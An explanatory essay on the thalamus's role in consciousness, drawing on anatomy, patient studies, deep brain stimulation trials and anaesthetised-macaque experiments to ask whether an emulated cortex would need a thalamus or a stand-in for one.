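# The thalamus and consciousness: would an emulated cortex need one?

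## The thalamus, the cortex and the question about emulation

The thalamus is a mass of grey matter near the centre of the brain, just above the brainstem, with one half on each side of the midline. Signals from the eyes, ears and skin pass through it on their way to the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and the cortex sends many signals back. Damage to certain parts of the thalamus often goes with loss of consciousness, and its cells fire differently in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia. Many neuroscientists therefore think the thalamus plays some role in consciousness, though they disagree about what that role is.

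The disagreement matters for brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a brain in a computer closely enough that the model works the same way as the original. A group building an emulation might well begin with the cortex and add the thalamus later or never. If a computer emulation could have experiences at all, whether one without a thalamus could have them would depend on what the thalamus does for consciousness in a living brain.

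### The thalamus and its loops with the cortex

The cortex is a few millimetres thick. Anatomists divide it into six layers, numbered from the surface down. Layer 1 holds few cell bodies and consists mostly of branches of deeper cells. Layers 2 and 3 connect mainly with other parts of the cortex, layer 4 receives much of the sensory input, and layers 5 and 6 send fibres down to the thalamus. This scheme is approximate. In *Neural selection in corticothalamocortical loops*, a review of August 2026, Munn, Müller and colleagues call the idea that every cortical area has the same six layers a "widespread oversimplification".

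The layer-5 pyramidal neuron is especially important for consciousness research. It is a large output cell with two sets of dendrites, the branches that receive input. One set is near the cell body and the other is in layer 1, at the end of a long apical dendrite, so the cell collects signals at two depths of the cortex.

The thalamus consists of nuclei, which are clusters of neurons with roughly similar connections. Whyte, Redinbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Thalamic contributions to the state and contents of consciousness*, count at least 30. Some, which neuroscientists call first-order, relay signals from the senses. The lateral geniculate nucleus, for instance, passes signals from the retina to the primary visual cortex. Sherman (2023), in *Thalamocortical Circuitry Matters*, complains that textbooks still depict the thalamus as a machine-like relay, if they depict it at all.

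Much of the thalamus takes its main input from the cortex. In these higher-order nuclei, signals from layer 5 of one cortical area make the thalamic cells fire, and those cells pass the signals on to other cortical areas. Much of the pulvinar, a large nucleus at the back of the thalamus, relays signals between visual areas in this way. Cortical areas that are directly connected therefore tend to be connected through the thalamus as well. The higher-order thalamus also includes the intralaminar nuclei, small groups of cells inside the sheet of white matter that divides the thalamus. These nuclei (among them the central lateral nucleus) and their close neighbours form the central thalamus, which surgeons and experimenters usually target when they stimulate the thalamus to raise arousal.

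A thin shell of inhibitory cells, the reticular nucleus, surrounds the thalamus. Fibres running in both directions between the thalamus and cortex excite these cells, which then inhibit the thalamus over a wider area than the one that excited them. The cortex can therefore excite a thalamic cell directly or inhibit it through the reticular nucleus. Both thalamic and reticular cells receive more synapses from the cortex than from their other inputs, as the anatomist Edward Jones noted in *Thalamic circuitry and thalamocortical synchrony* (2002).

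A thalamocortical loop is a circuit that runs from the cortex to the thalamus and back. In one such loop, a pyramidal neuron in layer 5 fires and excites cells in a higher-order nucleus of the thalamus. Those cells send fibres back to the cortex, where they contact layer-5 neurons on their apical dendrites in layer 1 and on other dendrites lower down. The returning signal changes how readily the layer-5 neurons respond to other input, and their firing drives the thalamus again. *Sleep spindles in primates*, a modelling paper on a rhythm of light sleep, describes this loop alongside another, in which thalamic cells project to the middle layers of the cortex and layer 6 supplies the feedback. The loops can influence each other within the cortex or through the reticular nucleus.

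Thalamic cells also produce single impulses at varying rates in waking, but fire in bursts in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, when a shift in the voltage across their membranes allows a calcium channel that is inactive in waking to open. Whyte and colleagues review evidence that these bursts help to time the slow waves of the sleeping cortex, in which neurons alternate between activity and silence. The thalamus can therefore keep sending signals to the cortex while a sleeper is unconscious.

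### Core and matrix cells

The best-known way of sorting thalamic cells came out of a question about consciousness. Jones (1998), in *The Core and Matrix of Thalamic Organization*, argued that if the whole cortex and thalamus work together in states such as waking, some pathway has to spread thalamic activity across many cortical areas. Earlier theories had assigned this role to the intralaminar nuclei. But when Jones stained the thalamus of macaque monkeys for two calcium-binding proteins, he found cells containing one of them, calbindin, throughout the thalamus. He called these cells the matrix. Cells containing the other protein, parvalbumin, were grouped within the matrix, and he called them the core.

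In this scheme, which Jones restated in 2001, core cells project to the middle layers of specific cortical areas and carry specific information, such as where on the retina light has fallen. Matrix cells project widely, largely to the upper layers, and modulate activity there. Most nuclei contain both kinds, but core cells dominate the sensory relays and matrix cells dominate most of the intralaminar nuclei. According to Whyte and colleagues, core cells tend to have strong effects on their targets, while matrix cells tend to have weaker and more graded effects.

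The division is a simplification, since some cells send one branch to layer 1 and another to layers 4 or 5. *Morphological diversity of single neurons in molecularly defined cell types*, which traced individual mouse neurons, found that 79 per cent of the cells it reconstructed outside the sensory and motor relay nuclei had branches more than a millimetre long in layer 1, as expected of matrix cells. But their shapes varied considerably, and a small fraction of core-type cells reached more than one cortical area. The protein markers also do not apply well across species. Thalamic neurons in rodents lack parvalbumin, according to *Local connections of excitatory neurons in motor-associated cortical areas of the rat*, so anatomists working on rats or mice have to identify core cells by where their fibres go.

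*A Reconsideration of the Core and Matrix Classification of Thalamocortical Projections* (Sherman and Usrey, 2024) argues for dropping the core and matrix scheme altogether. One counterexample is a group of calbindin-containing cells in the monkey's lateral geniculate nucleus. These cells reach layer 1, which should make them matrix cells, yet they preserve a precise map of the retina and do not branch to other cortical areas. Sherman and Usrey also object to equating "matrix" with "higher-order", because many higher-order nuclei project in an orderly way to the middle layers. On their reading of the anatomy, even the intralaminar nuclei mostly have specific and orderly projections. Munn and colleagues would keep such categories as heuristics, chosen according to the question being studied.

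The matrix label matters for emulation because a builder who took it literally might replace the intralaminar nuclei with one uniform signal to the upper layers of the whole cortex. If Sherman and Usrey are right, a living cortex receives much more structured input than that.

### The state and the contents of consciousness

The state of consciousness is whether, and how far, someone is conscious. The contents are what that person is conscious of, such as a face or a toothache. Anaesthesia changes the state, while turning from one painting to the next changes only the contents. Whyte and colleagues think the thalamus contributes to both. In their account, matrix cells support wakefulness and help set the threshold at which a stimulus becomes conscious, and core cells help keep a content in consciousness.

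A healthy adult can describe both, but many of the patients and all of the animals in this research cannot, so researchers have to infer them. To judge the state, clinicians check whether a patient opens their eyes, follows a moving object or obeys an instruction. Experimenters look for comparable signs of waking in animals and record the electroencephalogram (EEG), the brain's electrical activity at the scalp, which is slow and synchronised in deep sleep and fast and irregular in waking. Behaviour can mislead, because a paralysed patient may be fully conscious but show no response, and another patient may open their eyes without any other sign of awareness.

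In another test, which requires no behaviour from the subject, the experimenter delivers a magnetic pulse through the skull and records the EEG response. In waking and in REM sleep, the stage in which people most often have vivid dreams, the response is complex and spreads across regions. In non-REM sleep, anaesthesia and coma, it is simple and soon dies out. The REM result is the most informative because sleepers are unresponsive but often report a dream if woken.

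Whyte and colleagues, however, cite rodent experiments in which stimulating the deep cortical layers, which project to the thalamus, produced complex responses during conscious states, while stimulating the superficial layers did not. The complexity seems to depend on how the thalamus responds. A cortex without a thalamus might therefore fail the test even if it has experiences, because part of the circuit is missing.

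The contents of consciousness are harder to establish without speech. Experimenters can train an animal to make a particular movement when it detects a faint stimulus and treat the movement as a report, but people sometimes respond correctly to things they say they did not see, and animals may do the same. With unresponsive patients, researchers have asked them to imagine something and looked for matching brain activity. This works only if the patient can hear, understand and cooperate, so a negative result is weak evidence that the patient is not conscious. An emulated cortex without a body would be harder to test than any of these subjects, because it would have no behaviour to observe and nobody has calibrated a brain-based test on one.

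### What an emulation is, and why a builder might start with the cortex

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original from the same inputs, and an emulation does so by reproducing the original's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary is asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits. The model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

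A thalamic stand-in is a simpler signal or program that replaces the thalamus. In these terms, it is a simulated part inside an emulation. A cortex-only emulation reproduces the cells and connections of the cortex but leaves out the thalamus, though it may include a stand-in.

Nobody is close to emulating a human cortex. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in September 2025, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. Human-scale models existed, but they were feasibility tests that relied on much cruder data.

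Omitting the thalamus would barely reduce the number of neurons to emulate. Of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain, about 16 billion are in the cortex and 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. All the other regions, including the thalamus, hold fewer than a billion combined. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it contains at least 90 per cent of the neurons, so a model that lacked only the thalamus would still qualify.

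The better reason for starting with the cortex is that more data are available for it. Because light scatters in brain tissue, imaging at single-cell resolution reaches only about 1 to 1.5 millimetres into a mouse's brain, which covers much of the cortex but none of the thalamus. Researchers have imaged up to a million neurons at once across the mouse cortex. Electrodes can reach the thalamus but sample far fewer cells. Existing cortical models already use approximations of thalamic input.

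Experts disagree about whether a brain region can be emulated on its own. A faithful emulation may need the whole body and nervous system, or it may be possible to isolate the brain, or even just the cortex or the cerebellum. Zanichelli and colleagues, who describe this disagreement, expect modelling and experiments to settle it. They explicitly set consciousness aside. Their tests compare a model's activity and behaviour with the original's, and a cortex-only emulation could do well on them without the results showing whether it had any experience.

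### Three possible answers

A string quartet playing at night needs a lamp to read by and a cellist, and the music stops if it loses either. The lamp is an enabling condition, meaning that the performance needs it but it isn't part of the performance. A torch or a few candles could replace it without changing the music. The cellist's playing is a constituent, a part of the performance itself, and no amount of light can make up for losing it. Another player could take over, but only by doing what the cellist did, in time with the other three.

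If consciousness disappears when the thalamus is damaged, we cannot tell from that alone whether the thalamus was part of the conscious process or only something the process required.

If the thalamus is a constituent of consciousness, a cortex-only emulation would lack experience, however lifelike its activity. Adding a crude substitute for thalamic signals would not change that. The builder would have to emulate the thalamus or supply something that performed the same function in its loops with the cortex.

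If the thalamus is an enabling condition for consciousness, a stand-in could be enough for an emulated cortex. The stand-in might only have to supply steady excitation, or it might have to send signals with particular timing to particular layers of the cortex.

Alternatively, the cortex may not need the thalamus for consciousness. Thalamic damage would then end consciousness only because it disrupts the cortex, and a cortex that kept up normal activity through its own connections would be conscious without a thalamus or a substitute for one. The answer may also differ between parts of the thalamus, or between being conscious at all and what one is conscious of. For example, matrix cells could be an enabling condition for being conscious, while core cells could be part of the basis for the contents of consciousness.

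These possibilities matter ethically because something with experiences can suffer. Many philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that any computer emulation could have experiences. If one could, and the thalamus is part of consciousness itself, a laboratory could run, damage or erase a cortex-only emulation without hurting anyone. If the cortex does not need the thalamus, the same emulation might be capable of suffering as soon as it ran normally. On the enabling-condition view, builders might unintentionally supply the missing condition by adding background input just to keep the model's neurons firing at realistic rates.

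## Patients with a damaged thalamus and patients given thalamic stimulation

### Karen Ann Quinlan

Much of the case for the thalamus goes back to one patient, Karen Ann Quinlan. In 1975, aged 21, she took prescription sedatives and alcohol, and her heart and breathing stopped. Both returned within an hour of resuscitation, but she remained in a coma. Over the following months she began to sleep and wake in regular cycles. When awake she opened her eyes, yawned, grunted and grimaced, but her movements never had an apparent purpose and her eyes wandered at random. Patients in this condition are awake for part of the day but show no sign of awareness. Neurologists call it the vegetative state or, more recently, unresponsive wakefulness syndrome.

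Quinlan's parents won permission in court to have her taken off her ventilator. Doctors did so in 1976, but she could breathe without it and lived for another nine years.

Earlier post-mortem studies of vegetative patients had mostly described severe damage to the cortex, sometimes almost total loss of it. Kinney, Korein and colleagues (1994), in *Neuropathological Findings in the Brain of Karen Ann Quinlan*, expected to find the same in Quinlan's brain. They cut the central part of it into sections 20 micrometres thick and used a computer to reconstruct the damage in three dimensions. The worst damage was in the thalamus, which had shrunk on both sides. So much scar tissue had replaced its neurons that the borders between nuclei had disappeared. Several of the worst-affected nuclei connect with association cortex, which supports attention, planning and other functions beyond basic sensation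 and movement. Most of the intralaminar nuclei had also lost many cells, though one of them, the parafascicular nucleus, was only mildly damaged.

Quinlan's cortex was also damaged. Her brain weighed 835 grams, against a normal 1,300, partly because her cortex had shrunk. A strip along the top of both hemispheres, from the motor area back to the edge of the occipital lobe, was severely scarred. The primary visual cortex and the cerebellum had lost a great many neurons. But Kinney and colleagues saw no obvious loss of neurons across most of the remaining cortex. People who lose only the areas that Quinlan lost may be blind or inattentive, but they are still conscious. Kinney and colleagues therefore took the thalamic damage to be the main cause of her lack of awareness.

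They explained Quinlan's wakefulness separately. Cells in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and the basal forebrain (a region below the front of the cortex) send acetylcholine, noradrenaline and other arousing transmitters straight to the cortex without passing through the thalamus. These cells looked almost entirely normal in Quinlan. While she was awake, her EEG was mostly fast and low in voltage, which would suggest alertness in a healthy person. An emulated cortex might also produce a waking rhythm without being aware of anything.

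Kinney and colleagues did not think thalamic damage was the whole explanation. Part of the scarred strip belongs to a network that directs attention, so losing it probably made her condition worse. They also considered whether the thalamus had degenerated later, because thalamic neurons can die after losing the cortical cells they connect with, but thought this unlikely because the damage was severe, symmetrical and matched the territory of particular arteries. In a letter to the same journal, *The Brain of Karen Ann Quinlan*, Havton, Ohara and colleagues (1994) objected that the assessment was entirely qualitative. The objection is serious because the main conclusion depends on comparing how badly two structures were damaged, and cell counts would have made that comparison much more reliable.

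Her doctors could judge her awareness only from her behaviour, but they established that she could move well enough to respond if she had understood anything. This made it unlikely that she was conscious but paralysed.

### Vegetative patients as a group

Quinlan's thalamic damage was typical of vegetative patients. Adams, Graham and Jennett (2000), in *The neuropathology of the vegetative state after an acute brain insult*, examined the brains of several dozen people who had remained vegetative until they died, a month or more after their injury. At least four-fifths had thalamic damage. Widespread death of cortical neurons was less common, especially after head injuries.

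To learn which kinds of damage separate vegetative patients from other people with severe brain injuries, researchers have to compare the two groups. *Neuropathology in vegetative and severely disabled patients after head injury* (2001) compares 35 vegetative patients with 30 who were severely disabled but not vegetative when they died. The disabled patients had more bruising of the cortex but less often had diffuse axonal injury, in which the force of an accident tears nerve fibres throughout the white matter.

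Diffuse axonal injury makes the thalamic findings hard to interpret. It cuts fibres between cortical areas as well as those between the cortex and the thalamus, so a patient may lose awareness because cortical areas can no longer communicate with each other. Thalamic neurons may then die as a result of damage elsewhere. The central thalamus connects with so much of the brain that the number of dead cells there could simply reflect the total amount of damage.

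Researchers have tried to link consciousness to particular thalamic nuclei. *Thalamus and consciousness* (2025), a systematic review, covers 167 articles from about two decades of research, split almost evenly between humans and animals. The reviewers extracted 346 findings for or against a link between a nucleus or group of nuclei and consciousness, arousal or wakefulness, and 284 of them supported a link. The intralaminar group had the most support, with 94 of 102 findings in favor. Within that group, the centromedian-parafascicular complex, two adjoining nuclei that the reviewers treated as one, had the most support, with 38 of 40 findings in favor. The central lateral nucleus had 23 of 25.

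The ranking depends heavily on how often researchers have studied each nucleus. A nucleus's score is the share of its findings that are supporting, multiplied by the natural logarithm of its total number of findings. The paracentral nucleus came last among the intralaminar nuclei even though all four of its findings were supporting. If the central lateral nucleus had 40 findings and the same share of supporting ones as now, it would score about 3.39, almost level with the centromedian-parafascicular complex at 3.50. The count also gives a single patient the same weight as a large group, and 22 of the human studies described single cases. Surgeons and experimenters choose the intralaminar nuclei because they already expect them to matter, so much of the ranking may reflect that expectation.

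Brain scans published in 2026 suggest that nuclei outside the intralaminar group are involved in consciousness. The researchers measured functional connectivity, the degree to which activity in two regions rises and falls together, in 16 healthy volunteers under anaesthesia and 22 patients with disorders of consciousness. In the volunteers, connectivity changed most in the pulvinar. In the patients, it differed most from that of healthy people in a ventral lateral nucleus, part of a group usually associated with movement. These differences could be a result of unconsciousness rather than its cause, and because a different nucleus stood out in each group, it is doubtful that either one is a general switch for consciousness.

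### Strokes in the thalamus

A stroke can destroy part of the thalamus in someone whose cortex was working normally an hour earlier, so strokes isolate the effects of thalamic damage better than head injuries do. Hindman, Bowren and colleagues (2018), in *Thalamic Strokes That Severely Impair Arousal Extend Into the Brainstem*, assessed how alert 33 patients were in the first 12 hours after a thalamic stroke and compared this with the location of the damage. Damage near the centromedian and parafascicular nuclei was associated with lower alertness. However, four patients were in a coma or in a stupor, from which only vigorous stimulation rouses a patient, and in all four the damage extended beyond the thalamus into the brainstem.

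Because four patients is a small sample, Jaakkola, Likitalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with patients from Turku University Hospital in Finland in *Can Pure Thalamic Strokes Lead to Severe Impairment of Arousal?* They searched the records of 335 people treated in intensive care over 15 years and found nine who had fallen into a coma or stupor after a stroke involving the thalamus. Five woke up after doctors removed the clot, although part of the thalamus had died. The other four did not wake, and their damage again reached the brainstem. These four patients' lesions overlapped in a small region of the upper brainstem that was undamaged in the five who woke and in 500 stroke patients who had never lost consciousness. Of those 500, 22 had strokes confined to the thalamus, and only one of them was abnormally sleepy.

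The thalamus may still contribute to coma when the brainstem is injured too. *Neuroanatomical Basis of Coma in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, a preprint on 476 patients, 52 of them comatose, reports that combined damage to both structures predicted coma, and that adding damage to the cortex or cerebellum did not improve the prediction. Its conclusion that coma requires damage to both is harder to accept. The arteries at the back of the brain supply the brainstem and much of the thalamus, so strokes often damage the two together and their effects are hard to separate statistically. Jaakkola and colleagues also cite earlier work that links coma to injury in a small part of the brainstem.

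Thalamic damage alone is therefore a poor explanation for coma. According to Jaakkola and colleagues, in practically all the older reports of coma from thalamic injury, too, the damage probably extended into the brainstem.

Quinlan, who was in a vegetative state, was awake and had an almost intact brainstem, but she showed no sign of awareness. Jaakkola and colleagues limit their result to arousal and leave open whether the thalamus matters for awareness. The University of Iowa (2018) was less careful when it announced Hindman and colleagues' findings as evidence that the thalamus is not critical for keeping people "awake and conscious", since the researchers had assessed alertness, which Quinlan kept without showing any awareness.

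Studies of severe brain injury also suggest that arousal and awareness are separable. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* describes cats that woke after losing almost the entire thalamus, and cites a group of patients in whom arousal did not correlate with thalamic damage. Measures of awareness in such patients have correlated with it.

Studies of stroke patients cannot settle whether awareness needs the thalamus, because the patients usually keep much of it. In one series, damage to the middle of the thalamus impaired alertness in 92 per cent of patients when it was on both sides, but in 21 per cent when it was on only one. The undamaged side can apparently make up for much of the loss. Jaakkola and colleagues' comparison group would also have excluded anyone who was awake but unaware, because it consisted of people well enough to agree to take part, most of whom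 had had mild strokes.

Kinney and colleagues cite patients with tumours, strokes or degeneration restricted to the thalamus on both sides, who developed a dementia indistinguishable from dementia caused by widespread cortical disease. People with dementia have a severe loss of mental ability but are still conscious, so these cases are better evidence that the thalamus matters for thinking than that consciousness requires it.

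### The mesocircuit hypothesis

If an injury silences the thalamus without destroying it, electrical stimulation might restore its activity. The neurologist Nicholas Schiff proposed the mesocircuit hypothesis to explain how this could happen. Liu, Yang and colleagues describe the hypothesis as the main rationale for stimulating the thalamus in patients with chronic disorders of consciousness (*Deep brain stimulation and spinal cord stimulation for chronic disorders of consciousness*, 2026).

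The process begins with an injury that kills or disconnects neurons in many parts of the brain. The central thalamus loses much of its normal excitation, and the cortex also becomes less active. Both normally excite the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex whose main output cells need a lot of input to fire. With less input, these cells mostly stop firing.

The striatum's output cells inhibit the inner part of the globus pallidus, a neighbouring structure. When these cells stop firing, the globus pallidus becomes overactive and more strongly inhibits the central thalamus, which is already short of excitation. The thalamus then sends less excitation to the frontal cortex and the striatum, which keeps the striatum quiet and the globus pallidus overactive. The circuit can stay in this state indefinitely, and this may leave cortex that survived the injury largely inactive.

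On this account, electrical stimulation replaces some of the missing thalamic output. The pulses drive thalamic cells and their fibres, which excite the frontal cortex and the striatum, and the striatum can then inhibit the pallidum again. Stimulation needs living tissue to act on, so it cannot work if the cortex has been destroyed or the fibres leading to it have been cut. Quinlan would probably have been a poor candidate because so many of her thalamic neurons had died.

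Recordings from patients fit parts of this account. During surgery on three patients, researchers found far fewer active thalamic neurons in the vegetative state than in the minimally conscious state. Patients in the minimally conscious state show small, inconsistent but definite signs of awareness, such as occasionally obeying an instruction. In 23 other patients, the activity of the centromedian-parafascicular complex correlated with diagnosis and with how well the patients did after stimulation. Liu and colleagues note that such patients may not represent others, because they were selected for surgery on the basis that they seemed to have enough intact brain.

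*A human brain network linked to restoration of consciousness* (Warren, Raguž and colleagues, 2025) reports on 40 patients with electrodes in the same complex. Patients with more surviving grey matter, especially in the striatum, were more likely to improve. The hypothesis predicts this, but people with less brain damage tend to recover better with or without an electrode.

### Stimulating the thalamus in patients

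In 2007 Schiff and colleagues described a man who had been minimally conscious for six years after a head injury. Surgeons placed electrodes in the central thalamus on both sides of his brain. Over six months the team alternated periods with the current on and off, and the people assessing him did not know which was which. He was more responsive and controlled his limbs better when the current was on.

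This crossover design compares each patient with himself. Natural recovery should continue whether the current is on or off, but an effect of stimulation should come and go with the current. The result is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison would give, although it comes from one man who already had some awareness.

Schiff's group later tested stimulation in people who had regained consciousness after a head injury but still had trouble concentrating. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* summarises the study, whose results appeared in 2023. Six people had electrodes in the central lateral nucleus and a nearby bundle of fibres. The main measure was the time they took to join numbers and letters in alternating order. The researchers had set a 10 per cent improvement as the threshold for success, and all five people who completed the study passed it.

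Stanford University's *Research Consent Form* (2022) provides for random assignment to three groups, but so few people took part that comparing the groups could reveal little. People also tend to get faster at such tests with practice. Even if stimulation caused all of the improvement, it improved attention and mental speed in people who were conscious before surgery.

Results in patients with disorders of consciousness vary widely. A team in Zagreb implanted electrodes in 32 patients over ten years. Three of the five minimally conscious patients recovered full awareness, and four of the 27 vegetative patients improved, two of them to full awareness. In the largest pooled review that Liu and colleagues discuss, 74 per cent of minimally conscious patients and 26 per cent of vegetative patients responded. Among the 92 patients with thalamic electrodes in that review, 18.2 per cent had adverse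 events.

The share of patients who respond to deep brain stimulation depends greatly on how a response is defined. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Disorders of Consciousness* (2026) pools 81 patients from nine studies. They gained an average of 2.15 points on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which runs from 0 to 23 and rates responses to sights, sounds and instructions, among other things. About 40 per cent gained at least three points, the smallest change that clinicians consider important. In another analysis, which counted only a significant recovery of awareness as a response, seven of 49 patients from seven centres responded.

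All seven had received their electrodes within a year of injury. Early stimulation may work better because less tissue has wasted away, but patients are also most likely to recover without treatment in the first year, and none of the 49 was compared with a similar patient who had no electrode. The researchers concluded that stimulation could improve daytime awareness in the short term, but that they had too little evidence to say it changed the long-term course of recovery. The higher response rate among minimally conscious patients may also reflect natural recovery, since these patients are more likely to improve on their own.

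In a hospital series of 365 patients, 12 of the 37 who received stimulation had improved after a year, compared with 14 of the 328 who did not receive it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of improvement were still almost 12 times higher with stimulation. Liu and colleagues doubt that stimulation caused the whole difference, because doctors probably chose to operate on patients who already had better prospects.

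Comparing the same patients with the current on and off shows smaller effects. *Conscious behaviors following bilateral pallido-thalamic low frequency stimulation* describes five patients with electrodes in the pallidum as well as the thalamus. Two improved significantly. *Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness*, a review that lists patients individually, reports that one's average score rose from 6.1 to 8.4 and the other's from 11.7 to 13.8. The other three patients stayed about the same or declined slightly.

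*Clinical and neurophysiological effects of central thalamic deep brain stimulation* (Arnts, Tewarie and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman treated eight years after her injury, when spontaneous recovery was much less likely. She became more alert, followed objects with her eyes and could swallow again, but her score on the recovery scale did not rise. In an October 2026 review, Liu and colleagues still regard the treatment as experimental and call for large randomised trials that compare it with sham stimulation.

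Doctors have also applied ultrasound to the thalamus, which requires no surgery. *Modulation of cortical functional connectivity and spectrum with transcranial focused ultrasound* describes one patient whose recovery score rose from 11 to 20 over a course of treatment, enough to emerge from the minimally conscious state. Most patients with implanted electrodes show a much smaller change, but there was no sham treatment, so nobody can tell how much of this patient's improvement the ultrasound caused.

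### What the electrodes are stimulating

Even a clear benefit would not prove that the thalamus was responsible. An electrode affects any excitable tissue within a few millimetres, including passing fibres. Warren and colleagues found the best results when the electric field extended below the centromedian nucleus, into the parafascicular nucleus and a tract that connects the brainstem with the hypothalamus. Some patients may therefore have improved because the current reached arousal pathways outside the thalamus, which would fit the evidence from strokes.

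Stimulation of the spinal cord raises a similar problem. Surgeons place an electrode over the cord in the neck, hoping that the signals will travel up through the brainstem to the thalamus and cortex. In the large pooled review, 63 per cent of minimally conscious patients and 30 per cent of vegetative patients responded, close to the figures for electrodes in the thalamus. Both treatments might act on the same ascending system. Most of the patients who responded to either treatment may also have been going to recover anyway.

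Experiments on anaesthetised monkeys avoid some of these difficulties because the animals' brains are uninjured and researchers can turn the current on and off repeatedly.

Thalamic stimulation is relevant to designing a stand-in for the thalamus because its signal is so crude. A stimulator typically delivers identical pulses at 25 or 100 per second, regardless of what the cortex is doing. If such pulses can raise a patient's level of consciousness, some of what the injured brain lacks may be excitation rather than detailed information. But the pulses enter a living thalamus, whose surviving cells still receive signals from the cortex and distribute their output through their own connections. A cortex-only emulation would lack that circuitry, and evidence from patients does not yet show whether a regular pulse would be enough without it.

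## Anaesthetised macaques woken by thalamic stimulation

An anaesthetised monkey will not wake by itself while it receives a steady dose of the drug, so if it wakes when researchers stimulate its thalamus with an electric current, the current is the likely cause. Since 2020, at least four teams have tried this, each with two macaques, and all the teams saw signs of waking.

### How the monkeys woke

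In *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020) anaesthetised two male macaques with inhaled isoflurane or intravenous propofol. After at least two hours of stable anaesthesia, they passed current through a thin probe in the thalamus. Using 16 of its contacts at once, spaced 0.2 millimetres apart, they could stimulate most of the height of the central lateral nucleus. Each stimulation lasted between 15 seconds and a minute.

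The researchers rated five signs of arousal from 0 to 2, for a total of 0 to 10: movements of the limbs or face, movements of the mouth, movements of the trunk, eye opening, and changes in heart rate or breathing. Before stimulation, the monkeys nearly always scored 0 or 1. Over 261 blocks of stimulation, scores rose while the current was on and fell when it stopped. At best, the monkeys opened their eyes and blinked, made full reaches with a forelimb, and pulled away when someone pinched a toe.

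Most blocks did much less than this. Redinbaugh and colleagues called a block effective if the score reached 3. At 50 pulses per second, 55 blocks were effective, with an average score of 4.7, while the other 171 averaged 0.8. Many of the failures came from moving the probe around in search of the best site. They helped to locate it, because the monkeys woke more the nearer the probe was to the centre of the central lateral nucleus. A score of 3 is a low threshold for waking, though, since a monkey could reach it by swallowing while its heart rate changed by a fifth.

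Two control experiments make the result more convincing. The same pulses produced no movements in awake monkeys, so the current was probably not just driving the motor system. Stimulating either a frontal or a parietal area of the cortex by itself did not wake an anaesthetised monkey.

In *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* (2021), Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues anaesthetised their monkeys with propofol alone. They used larger electrodes, aimed at both the intralaminar nuclei and the neighbouring mediodorsal nucleus, and delivered 180 pulses per second in 28.5-second trials. These settings were close to those that had helped Schiff's minimally conscious patient in 2007. The researchers scored waking from 0 to 6, based on eye opening, movement, and responses to puffs of air at the face.

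For each monkey the team chose a high current that gave an average score above 2 and a low current that gave one below 2, so the scores differed between the two currents by design. One of the researchers, who attended every session, gave the scores, so her expectations could have influenced them. But the high current also had effects that did not depend on her judgement. Electrodes beside the eyes picked up more blinks in response to the air puffs, and the monkeys' hearts beat faster than they had before the drug.

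### What changed in the cortex

Redinbaugh and colleagues recorded 845 neurons across the central lateral nucleus, the frontal eye field (which helps to direct gaze) and the lateral intraparietal area (which is involved in attention). They compared waking with anaesthesia and with light non-REM sleep. Neurons in the central lateral nucleus fired less in both unconscious states, and more of their impulses came in bursts. In the cortex, firing clearly dropped only in the deep layers. Effective stimulation of the thalamus raised deep-layer firing again, though mainly in the parietal area.

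The team also measured coherence, or how closely electrical rhythms in two places keep in step. Under anaesthesia, coherence between the upper and deep layers of the same patch of cortex fell at all frequencies above 4 cycles per second, and effective stimulation restored much of it. Coherence between the frontal and parietal areas recovered more selectively. Redinbaugh and colleagues infer that the central lateral nucleus and the deep layers keep each other firing, which lets the deep layers influence the upper layers and send feedback to distant areas.

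In Bastos and colleagues' monkeys, cortical neurons fired 6 to 8 times per second before the drug and about once per second under a steady dose of propofol. High-current stimulation raised this to about 2.5 times per second. Other measures recovered more. Depending on the cortical area, slow-wave power returned 44 to 89 per cent of the way to its waking level, and fast gamma power 47 to 77 per cent. Blinking in response to air puffs recovered by only 36 per cent.

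Bastos and colleagues write that firing rose significantly in every area, but their table of recovery scores shows no significant change in the two frontal areas during stimulation. It does seem clear that a monkey can wake before its cortex is back to normal. When the propofol wore off naturally, the monkeys opened their eyes while their neurons were firing only 3 to 5 times per second. A substitute for the thalamus might therefore produce waking behaviour without restoring normal firing rates, so those rates would be a poor test of whether it had worked.

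The two teams disagree about how anaesthesia affects the layers of the cortex. Bastos and colleagues found that propofol reduced firing in all of them, and more in the upper layers than the deep ones. They also attribute a much larger role in unconsciousness to slow waves, whereas Redinbaugh and colleagues found that slow-wave power did not predict how aroused a monkey was.

Bastos and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Redinbaugh's team had anaesthetised its monkeys with ketamine, which acts on different receptors from propofol. It had also compared waking and anaesthesia in separate sessions, and therefore in different neurons, while Bastos and colleagues followed their animals into and out of unconsciousness within one session. The two teams also used different electrodes, currents and frequencies.

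The difference in stimulation cannot explain the disagreement about layers, since both teams found their layer effects without stimulating the thalamus. Ketamine and separate sessions are more plausible explanations, but neither accounts for Redinbaugh and colleagues' results in sleep. Those monkeys fell asleep on their own during recordings, and when the team compared the same neurons' activity during sleep and wakefulness, firing still fell only in the deep layers. Light sleep may affect the cortex differently from propofol, so both teams could be right about the state they studied.

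This disagreement leaves it unclear which cortical layers a substitute for the thalamus would need to support. Even knowing the layers would not fully settle where to send the signal, because the apical dendrite of a layer-5 neuron reaches up to layer 1, and the neuron may stop firing because it has lost input there.

### Frequency and position

At the sites where Redinbaugh and colleagues could wake a monkey, 50 pulses per second worked reliably, but 2, 10 and 200 did not. They point out that some neurons in the central lateral nucleus fire 40 to 50 times per second during wakefulness, so the pulses may have worked by imitating this activity. But the team searched for sites at 50 pulses per second and tried the other rates only at sites where that had worked, so they would have missed any site that responded only to 200.

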